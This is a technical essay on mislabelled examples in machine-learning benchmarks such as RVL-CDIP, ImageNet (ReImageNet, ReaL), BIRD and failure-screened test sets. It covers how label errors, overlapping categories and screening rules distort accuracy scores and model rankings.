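Classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP did worse when the codes were erased because they had learned to use them. Where the content of a page did not determine its label, the code helped them guess which label the archive had used. Models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP generally did slightly better without the codes, so the drop did not come from erasure making the pages harder to read.

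### How confident learning compared with the reviewers

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the RVL-CDIP test set, using probabilities from 11 kinds of classifier trained on the original labels. For this comparison they counted the pages marked unsure as wrong, which gave 4,719 wrong labels, or 11.8% of the test set.

| Result | Range across 11 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0–6.0% |
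| Share of labels flagged | 2.2–6.6% |
| Precision of the flags | 39.7–57.1% |
| Recall of the flags | 10.5–22.8% |

The estimates were too low by a factor of two to six. LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's image, words and layout, was the most accurate classifier, but it gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest wrong labels. Although its flags were the most precise, a team that chose it for its benchmark accuracy would have missed nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

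A simpler rule flags every page whose prediction differs from its label. It still missed most of the wrong labels, finding 23.5% to 38.4% of them, and 38.3% to 53.3% of its flags were correct. Confident learning's thresholds therefore discarded many correct flags without making the remaining ones much more reliable.

Recall was hardly better, between 11.1% and 26.1%, on the pages for which the reviewers had found a different, correct category. This measure leaves out pages with several valid labels, which may seem unfair to count as wrong because a classifier can't be expected to flag a label that fits.

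The results also varied widely between categories. These are averages over the 11 classifiers:

| Category | Labels wrong or unsure | Labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 63.5% | 14.9% |
| form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
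| resume | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 32.0% |

The number of flags is a poor guide to which categories need attention. "Letter" has about five times as many wrong labels as "presentation" but fewer flags.

The individual flags were more useful. When confident learning flagged a page that the reviewers had moved to another category, the classifier predicted the reviewers' category in 66.6% to 89.0% of cases. Larson and Leach conclude that such tools work for occasional mistakes but fail when nobody has defined the boundaries between categories. They base this on one dataset and call it a hypothesis, though the experiment in which CIFAR labels were moved in a fixed direction supports it.

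### Retraining on the repaired labels

If classifiers had learned the labelling mistakes, correcting only the test labels should reveal this. Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages and removed the 3,553 pages whose labels they could not correct. They then scored classifiers trained on the original labels, and trained new ones on corrected labels. They also tested both sets on 1,002 mostly recent documents from other sources.

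| Classifier | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Retrained as well | Other sources, before retraining | Other sources, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| DiT (image) | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5% | 93.6% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier (text and image) | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
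| LayoutLMv3 (text, image and layout) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

Removing thousands of badly labelled pages raised most classifiers' scores, as expected, but LayoutLMv3's fell slightly because it was so good at reproducing the original labels. On the 1,166 corrected pages, it predicted the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected label 15.7% of the time. A simple linear classifier that used only the words on the page predicted the original label 56.8% of the time and the corrected label 34.6% of the time.

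Retraining raised every classifier's score on the corrected test set by a further 2.2 to 2.8 points. The gains on documents from other sources were often much larger, so the original mistakes had done more harm than the test scores suggested. This comparison somewhat favours the retrained classifiers, since Larson and Leach labelled those documents by the same criteria as the corrections, although they included only clear examples of each category.

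Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain on the new documents came from handwritten pages. Its three trained versions recognised between 16% and 31% of these pages before retraining and 93% afterwards. The reviewers had moved 1,772 pages into "handwritten" from other categories. Almost all the codes on the original "handwritten" pages began with the same digit, so the label seems to have covered handwriting from one part of the archive, while handwritten pages from elsewhere were often labelled "scientific report", "budget" or "letter". A classifier could do well on such a category in the benchmark without learning to recognise handwriting in general.

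Larson and Leach corrected the labels and removed both the identification codes and the test pages with near-copies in the training set. The 13 classifiers they retrained then scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark, with LayoutLMv3 the best at 96.5%. The wrong labels had been lowering the scores while the codes and near-copies raised them, so the net change is much smaller than the effects of the individual problems.

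### When better classifiers hide an overlap

Classifiers can also learn which of two equally good labels a dataset uses for an image, for instance from incidental differences between the search results used to build two ImageNet categories.

Peychev and colleagues describe two opposing effects as ImageNet classifiers improve. The classifiers recognise more objects, so they more often give a valid answer that the dataset counts as wrong. They also get better at choosing the label that the dataset happens to use. The first effect was stronger for pictures of man-made objects, and errors from overlapping categories became more common. The second was stronger for living things, and these errors became rarer even though the categories still overlapped.

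When a picture shows several objects, such as an ox with a barn and a fence, the best classifiers can also learn which one the label is likely to name. As classifiers become more accurate, the number of errors in which they name another object in the picture first rises and then falls. An overlap that is easy to see in a mediocre classifier's confusion matrix may therefore be nearly invisible in an excellent classifier's.

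One remedy is to use a model that has never trained on the dataset's labels. OpenCLIP, for example, was close to guessing between "laptop" and "notebook", which revealed the overlap. Such a model cannot have learned the dataset's mistakes, but it has not learned the dataset's legitimate conventions either. In Larson and Leach's tests, one such model, SigLIP, correctly classified 92.3% of the documents from other sources but matched only 56.2% of the original RVL-CDIP test labels. Reviewing every disagreement would have meant checking about 17,500 pages, although only 4,719 had wrong or doubtful labels.

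### Estimating the errors that nobody disputes

Reviewers have often checked only disputed labels, because checking every label takes too much work. Peychev and colleagues describe an earlier relabeling of ImageNet in which annotators looked only at pictures that six models disagreed about. In another study, experts reviewed 676 mistakes by two strong models and found that in 298 cases the model's answer was right, the picture was ambiguous or the original label was faulty. Reviewers in both studies would have missed any wrong label that all the models had reproduced.

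On RVL-CDIP, even perfect reviewers who read every page on which a classifier disagreed with the label would have found only 2.8% to 4.5% of the test labels wrong, depending on the classifier, instead of 11.8%.

A random sample of the undisputed labels can correct such an estimate. Suppose a classifier disputes 800 of 10,000 labels, and reviewers find that half of those 800 are wrong. That makes 400 wrong labels, or 4% of the dataset, if the other 9,200 are all correct. The reviewers then check 500 of the 9,200 at random and find 15 wrong, which is 3%. The estimate becomes:

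share wrong = (800 × 0.50 + 9,200 × 0.03) / 10,000 = (400 + 276) / 10,000 = 6.8%

The sample is small, so the result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of undisputed labels that are wrong runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, which puts the total between 5.7% and 8.5%. Still, the estimate of 4% is clearly too low, and correcting it required reading only 500 more examples.

Checking only disagreements also overstates the classifier's accuracy. The classifier starts at 92%, because it agrees with 9,200 of the 10,000 labels. If its answer is right in all 400 cases where the reviewers reject the label, correcting those labels raises its accuracy to 96%. But it also agreed with about 276 wrong labels, and those answers still count as correct. Its accuracy against fully corrected labels would be (9,200 − 276 + 400) / 10,000, or about 93.2%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from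 checking only the disagreements.

Medical researchers know this problem from discrepant analysis, in which they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the cases where the two disagree. The new test's score goes up if the third test agrees with it and stays the same if not. The procedure can never lower the score, because nobody retests the patients for whom both tests gave the same wrong answer.

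*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that methodologists generally advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, which covers the evaluation of laboratory tests, also gives the practice as an example of how researchers can introduce bias. The same paper says that "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" are better terms when the reference is imperfect. By that standard, accuracy on RVL-CDIP would be better described as agreement with the dataset's labels.

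The bias may be worse in machine learning. Two medical tests can share a weakness, but developers usually train a classifier on the same labels they use to evaluate it, or on others made in the same way.

Reviewing disagreements is still useful if researchers keep the results separate from the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, investigated conflicting results with further tests and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance. Benchmark makers could likewise publish the disputed labels they have checked, and change the official score only after also checking a sample of the undisputed ones.

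RVL-CDIP also shows that sampling can work well. Before the full review, Larson and colleagues had checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, leaving aside pages that fitted several categories. The full review of the training pages found that 9.0% were wrong. The sample check missed some errors, perhaps because certain patterns become apparent only after reading thousands of pages, but its estimate was much closer than the one from confident learning on the test set.

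Sampling separately from each category matters when error rates differ as much as those of "resume" and "letter". A sample of 500 spread over 16 categories gives only about 31 examples of each. That is enough to notice that a third of the letters have the wrong label, but not to measure an error rate of 1.5%. Written criteria also matter, because someone who learned what a "letter" is from the pages with that label could easily accept the same memos that the classifiers did.

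## How far do corrected labels change scores and rankings?

Reviewers who find a defective category can merge it with another, split it, redefine it or drop it. They can also keep the categories and count any label that fits an example as correct. Any of these repairs can change the same classifier's score, so scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable.

### What each repair does to old results

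In the earlier example, a classifier sorted ten scanned pages into letters, memos and invoices. It got seven right, and its three errors all confused letters with memos. The table shows how its score of 70% would change.

| Repair | New score | What rescoring requires |
|---|---|---|
| Merge "letter" and "memo" | 100% | the confusion matrix |
| Drop "invoice" and its two pages | 62.5% | the confusion matrix |
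| Accept "letter" as well for one misclassified memo | 80% | the prediction for every page |
| Redefine "memo" so that one correctly classified memo becomes a letter | 60% | the prediction for every page |
| Split "memo" in two | unknown | new labels and a retrained classifier |

Merging categories raises the score or leaves it unchanged, but dropping a category can raise or lower it. Here, dropping invoices lowers the score because the classifier labelled them accurately.

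Accepting extra labels cannot lower a classifier's score as long as the original label still counts as correct. Redefining a category can lower it, because a classifier that learned the old definition is now marked wrong where the two definitions differ. Changing only a category's name does not affect the score of a classifier that outputs a category number, but it greatly affects the scores of models such as OpenCLIP that take the names as input.

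Splitting does the most damage to comparisons. An old classifier has never learned the new categories, so its published score can't be converted.

### How ImageNet got its new labels

Volkov and colleagues combined several of these repairs in ReImageNet, their relabeling of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They kept all 1,000 categories but renamed or redefined some. They also allowed several labels per picture, treated near-synonyms as equal when scoring, and excluded pictures that fitted no category.

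Seven people did the labelling. They were not experts in the hardest categories, such as species of wild animals, but some knew a lot about rocks, dogs or cars, and they worked on subjects they knew where possible. Each first practised on categories chosen for their difficulty until the researchers judged the results good enough.

They worked through 97 groups of related categories, with a median of seven categories per group. The largest group had 59 kinds of bird. They based their working definitions on the pictures instead of WordNet. WordNet's definition of "ear" covers the spike of any grain, but nearly all the pictures show corn. They discussed difficult cases in a group chat and preferred to rename a category rather than discard its pictures.

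The annotators had a rule for each kind of overlap:

- If one category contained another, they chose the narrower one, and the software added the broader one.
- If one object was part of another, as a space bar is part of a keyboard, they labelled both.
- If two categories were near-synonyms, they always used the same one.
- If two categories overlapped in some other way, they gave the object both labels. A wall clock with hands is both a "wall clock" and an "analog clock", though some wall clocks are digital.

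Besides OpenCLIP's list of likely categories, the annotators saw five boxes that an object detector proposed for each picture. They could accept, change or ignore the boxes, mark an object as "not sure", or say that the picture contained nothing from the 1,000 categories.

The researchers periodically gave the same pictures to several annotators without telling them, and compared the results. These checks repeatedly revealed questions that the guidelines did not answer, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a reflection of a face counts as a face. The team decided to label such objects and mark them as imitations or reflections.

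Because the rules had changed during the first round, the annotators began a second, checking the pictures again under the final definitions. This time the suggestions came from multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text. The second round was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results, but they expected only minor changes.

Some pictures remain a matter of judgement. Two photographs show white cream on someone's skin that could be either body paint or sunscreen. The annotators called it body paint in the one where the background looked like a festival, and sunscreen in the one where the person was on a beach.

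The new labels divide the 50,000 pictures as follows:

| | One new label | Several new labels | No category fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label fits | 28,685 | 15,279 | – |
| Original label is wrong | 2,763 | 1,387 | 1,886 |

The bottom row adds up to 6,036 pictures, or about 12%, so the 12% includes the 3.8% for which no category fits. The 33.3% with several labels are mostly pictures of several things. All the labels belong to a single box in only 912 of those 16,666 pictures.

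### Scoring a prediction against several labels

ReImageNet counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the picture's labels or a category equivalent to one of them:

αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise

accuracy = (sum of all αᵢ) / (number of pictures with at least one label)

Here pᵢ is the model's prediction for picture i. Lᵢ* is the set of that picture's new labels, plus any categories listed as equivalent to them, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer".

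The photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" now has eight labels: computer mouse, computer keyboard, space bar, desk, cellular telephone, sweatshirt, T-shirt and window shade. A model that predicts "desk" for it scored 0 under the original label and scores 1 under the new ones, while a model that predicts "barbershop" scores 0 under both.

The new labels can also lower a model's score. The picture of a suspension bridge and a cliff was originally labelled "pier", so a model that predicts "pier" drops from 1 to 0 on that picture. If the same model had answered "desk" for the first picture, its accuracy over the two would be 50% under both sets of labels, although it gets a different picture right each time. An unchanged score therefore does not mean the corrections had no effect.

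### Which models gained

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both the original and the new labels, on the 48,114 pictures that fit at least one category. The last column of the table gives each model's gain as a share of its original errors.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multimodal language models** | | | | |
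| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 18% |
| **Models that match pictures to names** | | | | |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 20% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 | 18% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 17% |
| **Models that use ImageNet's training labels** | | | | |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 9% |
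| EffNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 9% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1% |

The language models gained the most points, but they also started with the most errors. As a share of each model's initial errors, their gains are similar to the SigLIP models'. The difference is clearer between these six models and the four that use ImageNet's training labels, which gained less than half as much by this measure. That fits Volkov and colleagues' explanation that models relying less on ImageNet's labels are more sensitive to the labels' quality.

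EVA-02 had the highest score and gained almost nothing from the corrected labels, because its losses nearly cancelled out its gains. It gave a right answer for about 1,396 of the 4,150 pictures whose original label was wrong but which do fit some category, yet its total number of correct answers rose by only about 24. It must therefore have lost credit on at least 1,372 pictures. A model can lose credit only where it had repeated a wrong label, so EVA-02 had reproduced at least 33% of the wrong labels in this group.

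GPT-5.4 gave a right answer for 44% of the same 4,150 pictures, compared with 34% for EVA-02, even though GPT-5.4 did far worse on the dataset as a whole. Some of this advantage may come from the suggestions that annotators saw, because OpenCLIP and language models produced them, and those models resemble GPT-5.4 and SigLIP more than they resemble EVA-02.

### Why the new scores can't be compared with the old ones

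Accepting several labels raises scores even if every original label was right. For the 16,666 pictures with several labels, Volkov and colleagues also counted how often a prediction matched only the largest objects. The predictions are the same in every row.

| Labels accepted | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest object | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| Two largest | 72.1% | 84.7% |
| Three largest | 75.8% | 89.2% |
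| All | 77.2% | 91.1% |

EVA-02's score rises by 32 points as the rule becomes more lenient. The lenient rule accepts true answers, such as "desk" for a picture with a desk in it, but it lets a model name whichever object is easiest for it to identify. The original test required the model to name the object that the dataset's makers had searched for.

Leniency also accounts for part of the gains from relabeling. GPT-5.4 had about 2,454 more correct answers under the new labels. It got 1,831 pictures right whose original label was wrong, so those pictures can account for at most 1,831 of the added correct answers. The other 623 or more, at least a quarter of the gain, come from pictures whose original label was valid but for which the new rule also accepts another answer.

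The crops containing exactly one labelled object can again be scored by a strict rule, and Volkov and colleagues describe them as compatible with the older single-label tests. The scoring rule is compatible, but the pictures are different, so a fair comparison over time would require running the older models on the crops as well. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole pictures to 77.8% on the crops, and SigLIP2-g's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%, which put SigLIP2-g in first place. Models trained on whole ImageNet pictures may have learned to rely on the surroundings that cropping removes.

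### Rankings in the 2021 audit

A benchmark could get every score wrong and still put the models in the right order. For someone choosing between two models, the order may be all that matters. Northcutt and colleagues examined this in their 2021 audit of ten datasets, for which they estimated these error rates:

| Dataset | Labels wrong |
|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 0.54% |
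| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 (pictures) | 1.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (pictures) | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (drawings) | 10.12% |

These figures are minimums. For ImageNet, experts also checked a random sample of pictures that confident learning had not flagged, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. They found problems with 16% of the labels in this sample, which raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole validation set to nearly 20%. In more than half of the problem cases in the sample, two labels fitted the picture, so the share of labels that were simply wrong was much lower.

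Correcting these errors hardly changed the overall ranking, but the order of 34 ImageNet models changed a lot when Northcutt and colleagues scored them only on the 1,428 pictures for which reviewers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first.

These 1,428 pictures made up only 2.9% of the test set after pictures without a clear answer were removed, too few to affect the overall ranking. To test the effect of more frequent errors, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures at random. Once the mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of the remainder, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. By my arithmetic, that requires removing roughly 70% of the correctly labelled pictures.

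An invented example shows why rankings change. Suppose a large model is right on 80% of the correctly labelled pictures and 30% of the mislabelled ones, while a small model is right on 76% of the correctly labelled pictures and 70% of the mislabelled ones. If 2.9% of the pictures are mislabelled, the large model leads 78.6% to 75.8%. If 10% are mislabelled, the small model leads 75.4% to 75.0%.

The result probably exaggerates how well small networks do. Confident learning used a ResNet-50 to find the errors, and the 1,428 pictures are those for which reviewers accepted its suggested label. This favours networks that make similar predictions, probably including other ResNets, so the result may not hold for errors found in other ways. In ReImageNet, 8.6% of the scored pictures had a wrong original label, close to the share at which ResNet-18 had taken the lead. But EVA-02 still came first,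 and the largest gains went to models that hadn't learned from ImageNet's labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether wrong labels change a ranking depends on whether the models can predict them. Suppose someone replaces 10% of a benchmark's labels with random ones from a long list. Models can match these only by luck, so every model loses about a tenth of its correct answers. A model that was right 90% of the time now scores about 81%, and one that was right 85% scores about 76.5%. The lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but the order stays the same unless chance favours the weaker model.

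A model can learn systematic labelling errors, such as memos labelled as letters, because they follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong in this way, and two models are each right on 90% of the remaining examples, which contributes 81 percentage points to each model's score. On the mislabelled examples, model A reproduces the wrong label half the time and gives the true one 40% of the time, while model B never reproduces the wrong label and gives the true one 90% of the time. A leads by 86% to 81% under the original labels, but B leads by 90% to 85% under the corrected ones.

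This difference helps explain why simulated errors often leave rankings almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks for language models. A small model labels the questions by subject with about 87% accuracy. To test how much its mistakes matter, the researchers changed some of the labels and ranked 15 models again.

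Errors in up to 1.5% of the labels had a negligible effect. Even with 30% of the labels changed, the average Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.956 for random changes and 0.960 for changes that imitated the small model's usual mistakes.

The labels in this simulation, though, only record each question's subject. Moving a chemistry question to "culture" changes which subject score it counts towards, but a model that answered it correctly is still correct. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the effects of wrong answer keys, and the similar results for systematic changes do not show that systematic errors in general are harmless. Changing the labels also mixes the subjects, which makes their rankings more alike and can hide real differences between models.

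The choice of questions had a clearer effect. When the researchers drew samples with different mixtures of English-language subjects, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points on average. Dropping a category can also change a benchmark's mixture, even if every remaining label is correct.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested the effect of errors in labels that do determine the score. Their benchmark measures whether language models resist harmful requests and notice culturally sensitive details in ten countries. GPT-5.2 judges the responses, and it agreed with human reviewers on 82.9% of the responses to harmful requests and 87.6% of those in the cultural test. Choi and colleagues flipped its judgements at random, at rates based on these disagreements and, in some versions, at higher rates. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the average rank correlation stayed between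 0.933 and 0.975.

The ten leading models' scores were also far apart, with 2.8% to 98.8% of harmful requests succeeding, so random errors were unlikely to reverse the order of most pairs. Choi and colleagues note that their test does not rule out systematic bias. For example, if GPT-5.2 judged responses in its own style more leniently, flipping labels at random would not reveal this.

ReImageNet's corrections changed the order of four of the 45 possible pairs among its ten models. In each of these, a SigLIP model overtook EffNetV2 or DINOv3, both of which use ImageNet's training labels. The corrections thus favoured models that had not learned the dataset's conventions, but only by enough to reverse small leads of 0.33 to 1.62 points. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is high, at 0.92, but the changes still matter to someone choosing between SigLIP2 and EffNetV2.

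### Doubt at the top of a leaderboard

The gaps between systems on a leaderboard are often smallest at the top, where readers pay most attention. One example is BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL, the language used to search databases. It scores a system by running its query and comparing the result with that of a reference query, which serves as the label. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 of its questions by hand in *SALUS* and found that 34% of the references were wrong. Some contained mistakes, such as returning one account when several met the conditions. In other cases the question was ambiguous. The "average score" of a school district could mean the score of a single school or the mean across all its schools.

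BIRD's makers had corrected many references in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty ones in this sample remained unchanged. To estimate the error rate in the whole revised development set of 1,534 questions, Zhou and colleagues had four language models write their own queries and combined several kinds of evidence about where these differed from the references. Their program flagged 37.2% of the questions. On the hand-checked sample it had caught 86% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones, so they adjusted the figure:

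share wrong = (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) = 0.37

The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 43%. Other audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to more than 50%, partly because they define an error differently.

Zhou and colleagues then asked how large a lead has to be to survive corrections. Correcting one reference can change each system's score by at most 1/1,534, and so the gap between two systems by at most 2/1,534. If all of the roughly 564 faulty references changed the gap by this maximum, in random directions, the standard deviation of the total change would be:

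2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.1 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.645, for a one-sided 95% confidence level, gives a threshold of 5.09 points. None of the next 20 systems on the leaderboard trailed the leader by that much, so the leader's advantage over each of them is not statistically significant at this level.

This threshold rests on the extreme assumption that every correction moves the gap between two systems by the maximum. That happens only when one system gains a correct answer and the other loses one. If both systems had written the same query, correcting the reference would not change the gap. If only a fifth of the corrections changed the gap, each by half the maximum, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 points. That would separate some of the 20 systems from the leader, but close rivals would still be indistinguishable.

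The calculation also assumes that corrections are as likely to help one system as the other. If only one system has learned BIRD's mistakes, most corrections will help the other, and even a lead of more than 5.09 points could disappear.

BIRD also has a hidden test set, but it may not provide an independent check. The top 30 systems ranked more similarly on the two sets than Zhou and colleagues expected from their estimate of the noise. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.664 rather than the expected 0.41. They suggest that the two sets may contain similar mistakes, which would favour the same systems on both. The systems may also differ in real ability by more than the pessimistic noise estimate allows, and the agreement alone cannot show which explanation is right.

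Rescoring real systems on corrected references is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues that did this after finding errors in more than half of a smaller BIRD set. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the rankings.

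## Why do test sets built from model failures collect wrong labels?

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer help anyone choose between them. Researchers often respond by building a harder benchmark. A common method is the failure screen, in which they run some models on a large pool of examples and keep only the examples that the models get wrong.

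People who build test sets from model failures want hard examples, such as a photograph of a half-hidden object. But a correct answer also counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so the test set collects mislabelled examples too. Better models learn to recognise the half-hidden object, but they are still marked wrong on most of the mislabelled examples.

### The arithmetic of a failure screen

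The share of wrong labels in the new test set depends on three numbers:

- π is the share of labels in the original pool that are wrong.
- c is the share of the wrongly labelled examples that survive the screen.
- f is the share of all examples that survive.

In a pool of N examples, πN have wrong labels, and πcN of those survive. There are fN survivors altogether, so the share of survivors with a wrong label is:

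θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images in a pool have wrong labels. The screen keeps 600 of these and 400 of the 9,000 with correct labels. Then π is 0.10, c is 0.60 and f is 0.10, so θ is 0.60. This means 60% of the new test set is mislabelled, compared with 10% of the pool.

Screening with better models raises the share of mislabelled images in the test set. If the models fail on only 100 of the correctly labelled images but still fail on 600 of the mislabelled ones, the share rises to 600/700, or 86%.

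The share rises whenever c is larger than f. It can also fall if the models have learned to repeat the wrong labels. For example, the classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on RVL-CDIP all predict "advertisement" for the 43 placeholder pages wrongly given that label, so a screen built from those classifiers would discard the pages.

### What 66 classifiers all get wrong

Haolin Guo measured the effect on ImageNet in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026). Guo used 103 public classifiers: 67 trained with ImageNet's labels, 22 that match pictures to category names, and 14 that learned from much larger collections before being adapted to ImageNet. Guo ran hundreds of screens on the 50,000 validation pictures and looked up the pictures they selected in two relabelings. The main one was ReImageNet. The other was ReaL, from 2020, whose raters accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed.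 For 86% of the pictures, the two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right.

Guo starts from 5,410 wrong labels among 48,912 pictures, or 11.1%. ReImageNet's own figure is slightly higher, at 6,036 among all 50,000, or about 12%. The figures differ because Guo left out the 2% of pictures on which an annotator was unsure, many of which ReImageNet had evidently counted as wrong.

| Screen | Pictures kept | Wrong labels among them |
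|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers fail | 14.6% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The last screen kept 1,892 pictures. With ReaL as the standard, 69% of them have wrong labels instead of 61%.

By these figures, about 21% of the wrong labels survived the strictest screen, compared with under 2% of the correct ones. The other 79% dropped out because at least one of the 66 classifiers had reproduced them. If the classifiers had learned fewer of ImageNet's mistakes, an even larger share of the surviving labels would have been wrong.

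Another 26% of the surviving pictures have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have been marked wrong only for naming a different one. For 71% of the survivors, at least one classifier named something that was in the picture. Only 204 pictures, or 11%, were the kind a test-set builder wants, with one labelled object, a correct label and no classifier able to name the object.

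Guo also ranked the pictures by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label, much as methods for finding suspect labels do, and took as many of the lowest-ranked pictures as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77% of them. A strict failure screen is therefore about as good at finding wrong labels as a method designed to find them.

### Predicting the share of wrong labels

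Screens can be stricter because more models have to fail, or because each model has to fail on more versions of the picture, such as different crops. Guo found that this choice matters less than how many pictures survive. One curve describes 462 screens with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

θ ≈ 1.3 × π / f^0.47

If a screen keeps 10% of ImageNet's pictures, about 43% of those kept should have wrong labels, since the curve gives 1.3 × 0.111 / 0.1^0.47 = 0.43. Each time the number of pictures kept halves, the share with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4.

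Guo fitted the curve to 66 of the classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels, then tested it on screens built from the two other families, using a separate version of the curve for each way of making a screen stricter. The average error was 2.4 points for both families. That is a good result for new models, but the tests used the same pictures, so they don't show how well the curve would work on new ones.

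Guo next applied the selection rules of three published test sets to ImageNet's validation pictures. ImageNet-D consists of computer-generated pictures that four models all got wrong. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong when choosing among 200 categories. Guo also applied three screens to ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer pictures that other researchers collected by ImageNet's original procedure and later relabelled.

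| Screen | Wrong labels predicted | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The curve was too low for the stricter screens on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10, and its average error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1 points. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, yet about half of the pictures that the strictest screens kept were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). Good classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled picture in CIFAR-10, so a strict screen has few pictures to collect apart from the mislabelled ones.

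ImageNet-A's rule gave the opposite result because it restricted the classifier's answers. A classifier that would have chosen one of the 800 excluded categories must choose another, which is often the label. Guo found that this removed correctly and wrongly labelled pictures from the test set at about the same rate. The restriction reduced the share of pictures kept from 6.9% to 2.3%, but the share of those with wrong labels fell only from 28% to 24%. In the formula, c and f fell together, so a prediction based on f alone greatly overestimates how selective the rule is.

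The relation θ = πc/f always holds, but the curve shows only how c varied on one set of pictures. Anyone building a test set from a new pool should check a sample of the survivors before relying on the curve.

### Wrong labels in the released test sets

The replays show what a rule does on its own. Builders usually also hand-check the pictures the rule keeps, so the released test sets could have fewer wrong labels than those in the replays.

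ImageNet-Hard is not much cleaner. Its makers removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of its 10,980 pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, which let Guo look up corrected labels for 5,464 of them. For 32% of these, every label that ImageNet-Hard accepts was wrong.

No relabeling was available for the other half of the pictures. One volunteer judged 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, and found that 41% of the 143 clear enough to decide had wrong labels. The rate was highest, at 66%, for pictures from ObjectNet, whose labels record what the photographer was holding or had set up. Some of those labels may be correct even though nobody could recognise the object from the photograph.

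For ImageNet-A, the same volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of 140 pictures (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole. After the screen for model errors, people selected clear pictures of a single object, which probably removed most of the bad labels. The evidence is thin, however, because the volunteer could not decide on another 60 pictures. Depending on how many of those are mislabelled, the share of wrong labels across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

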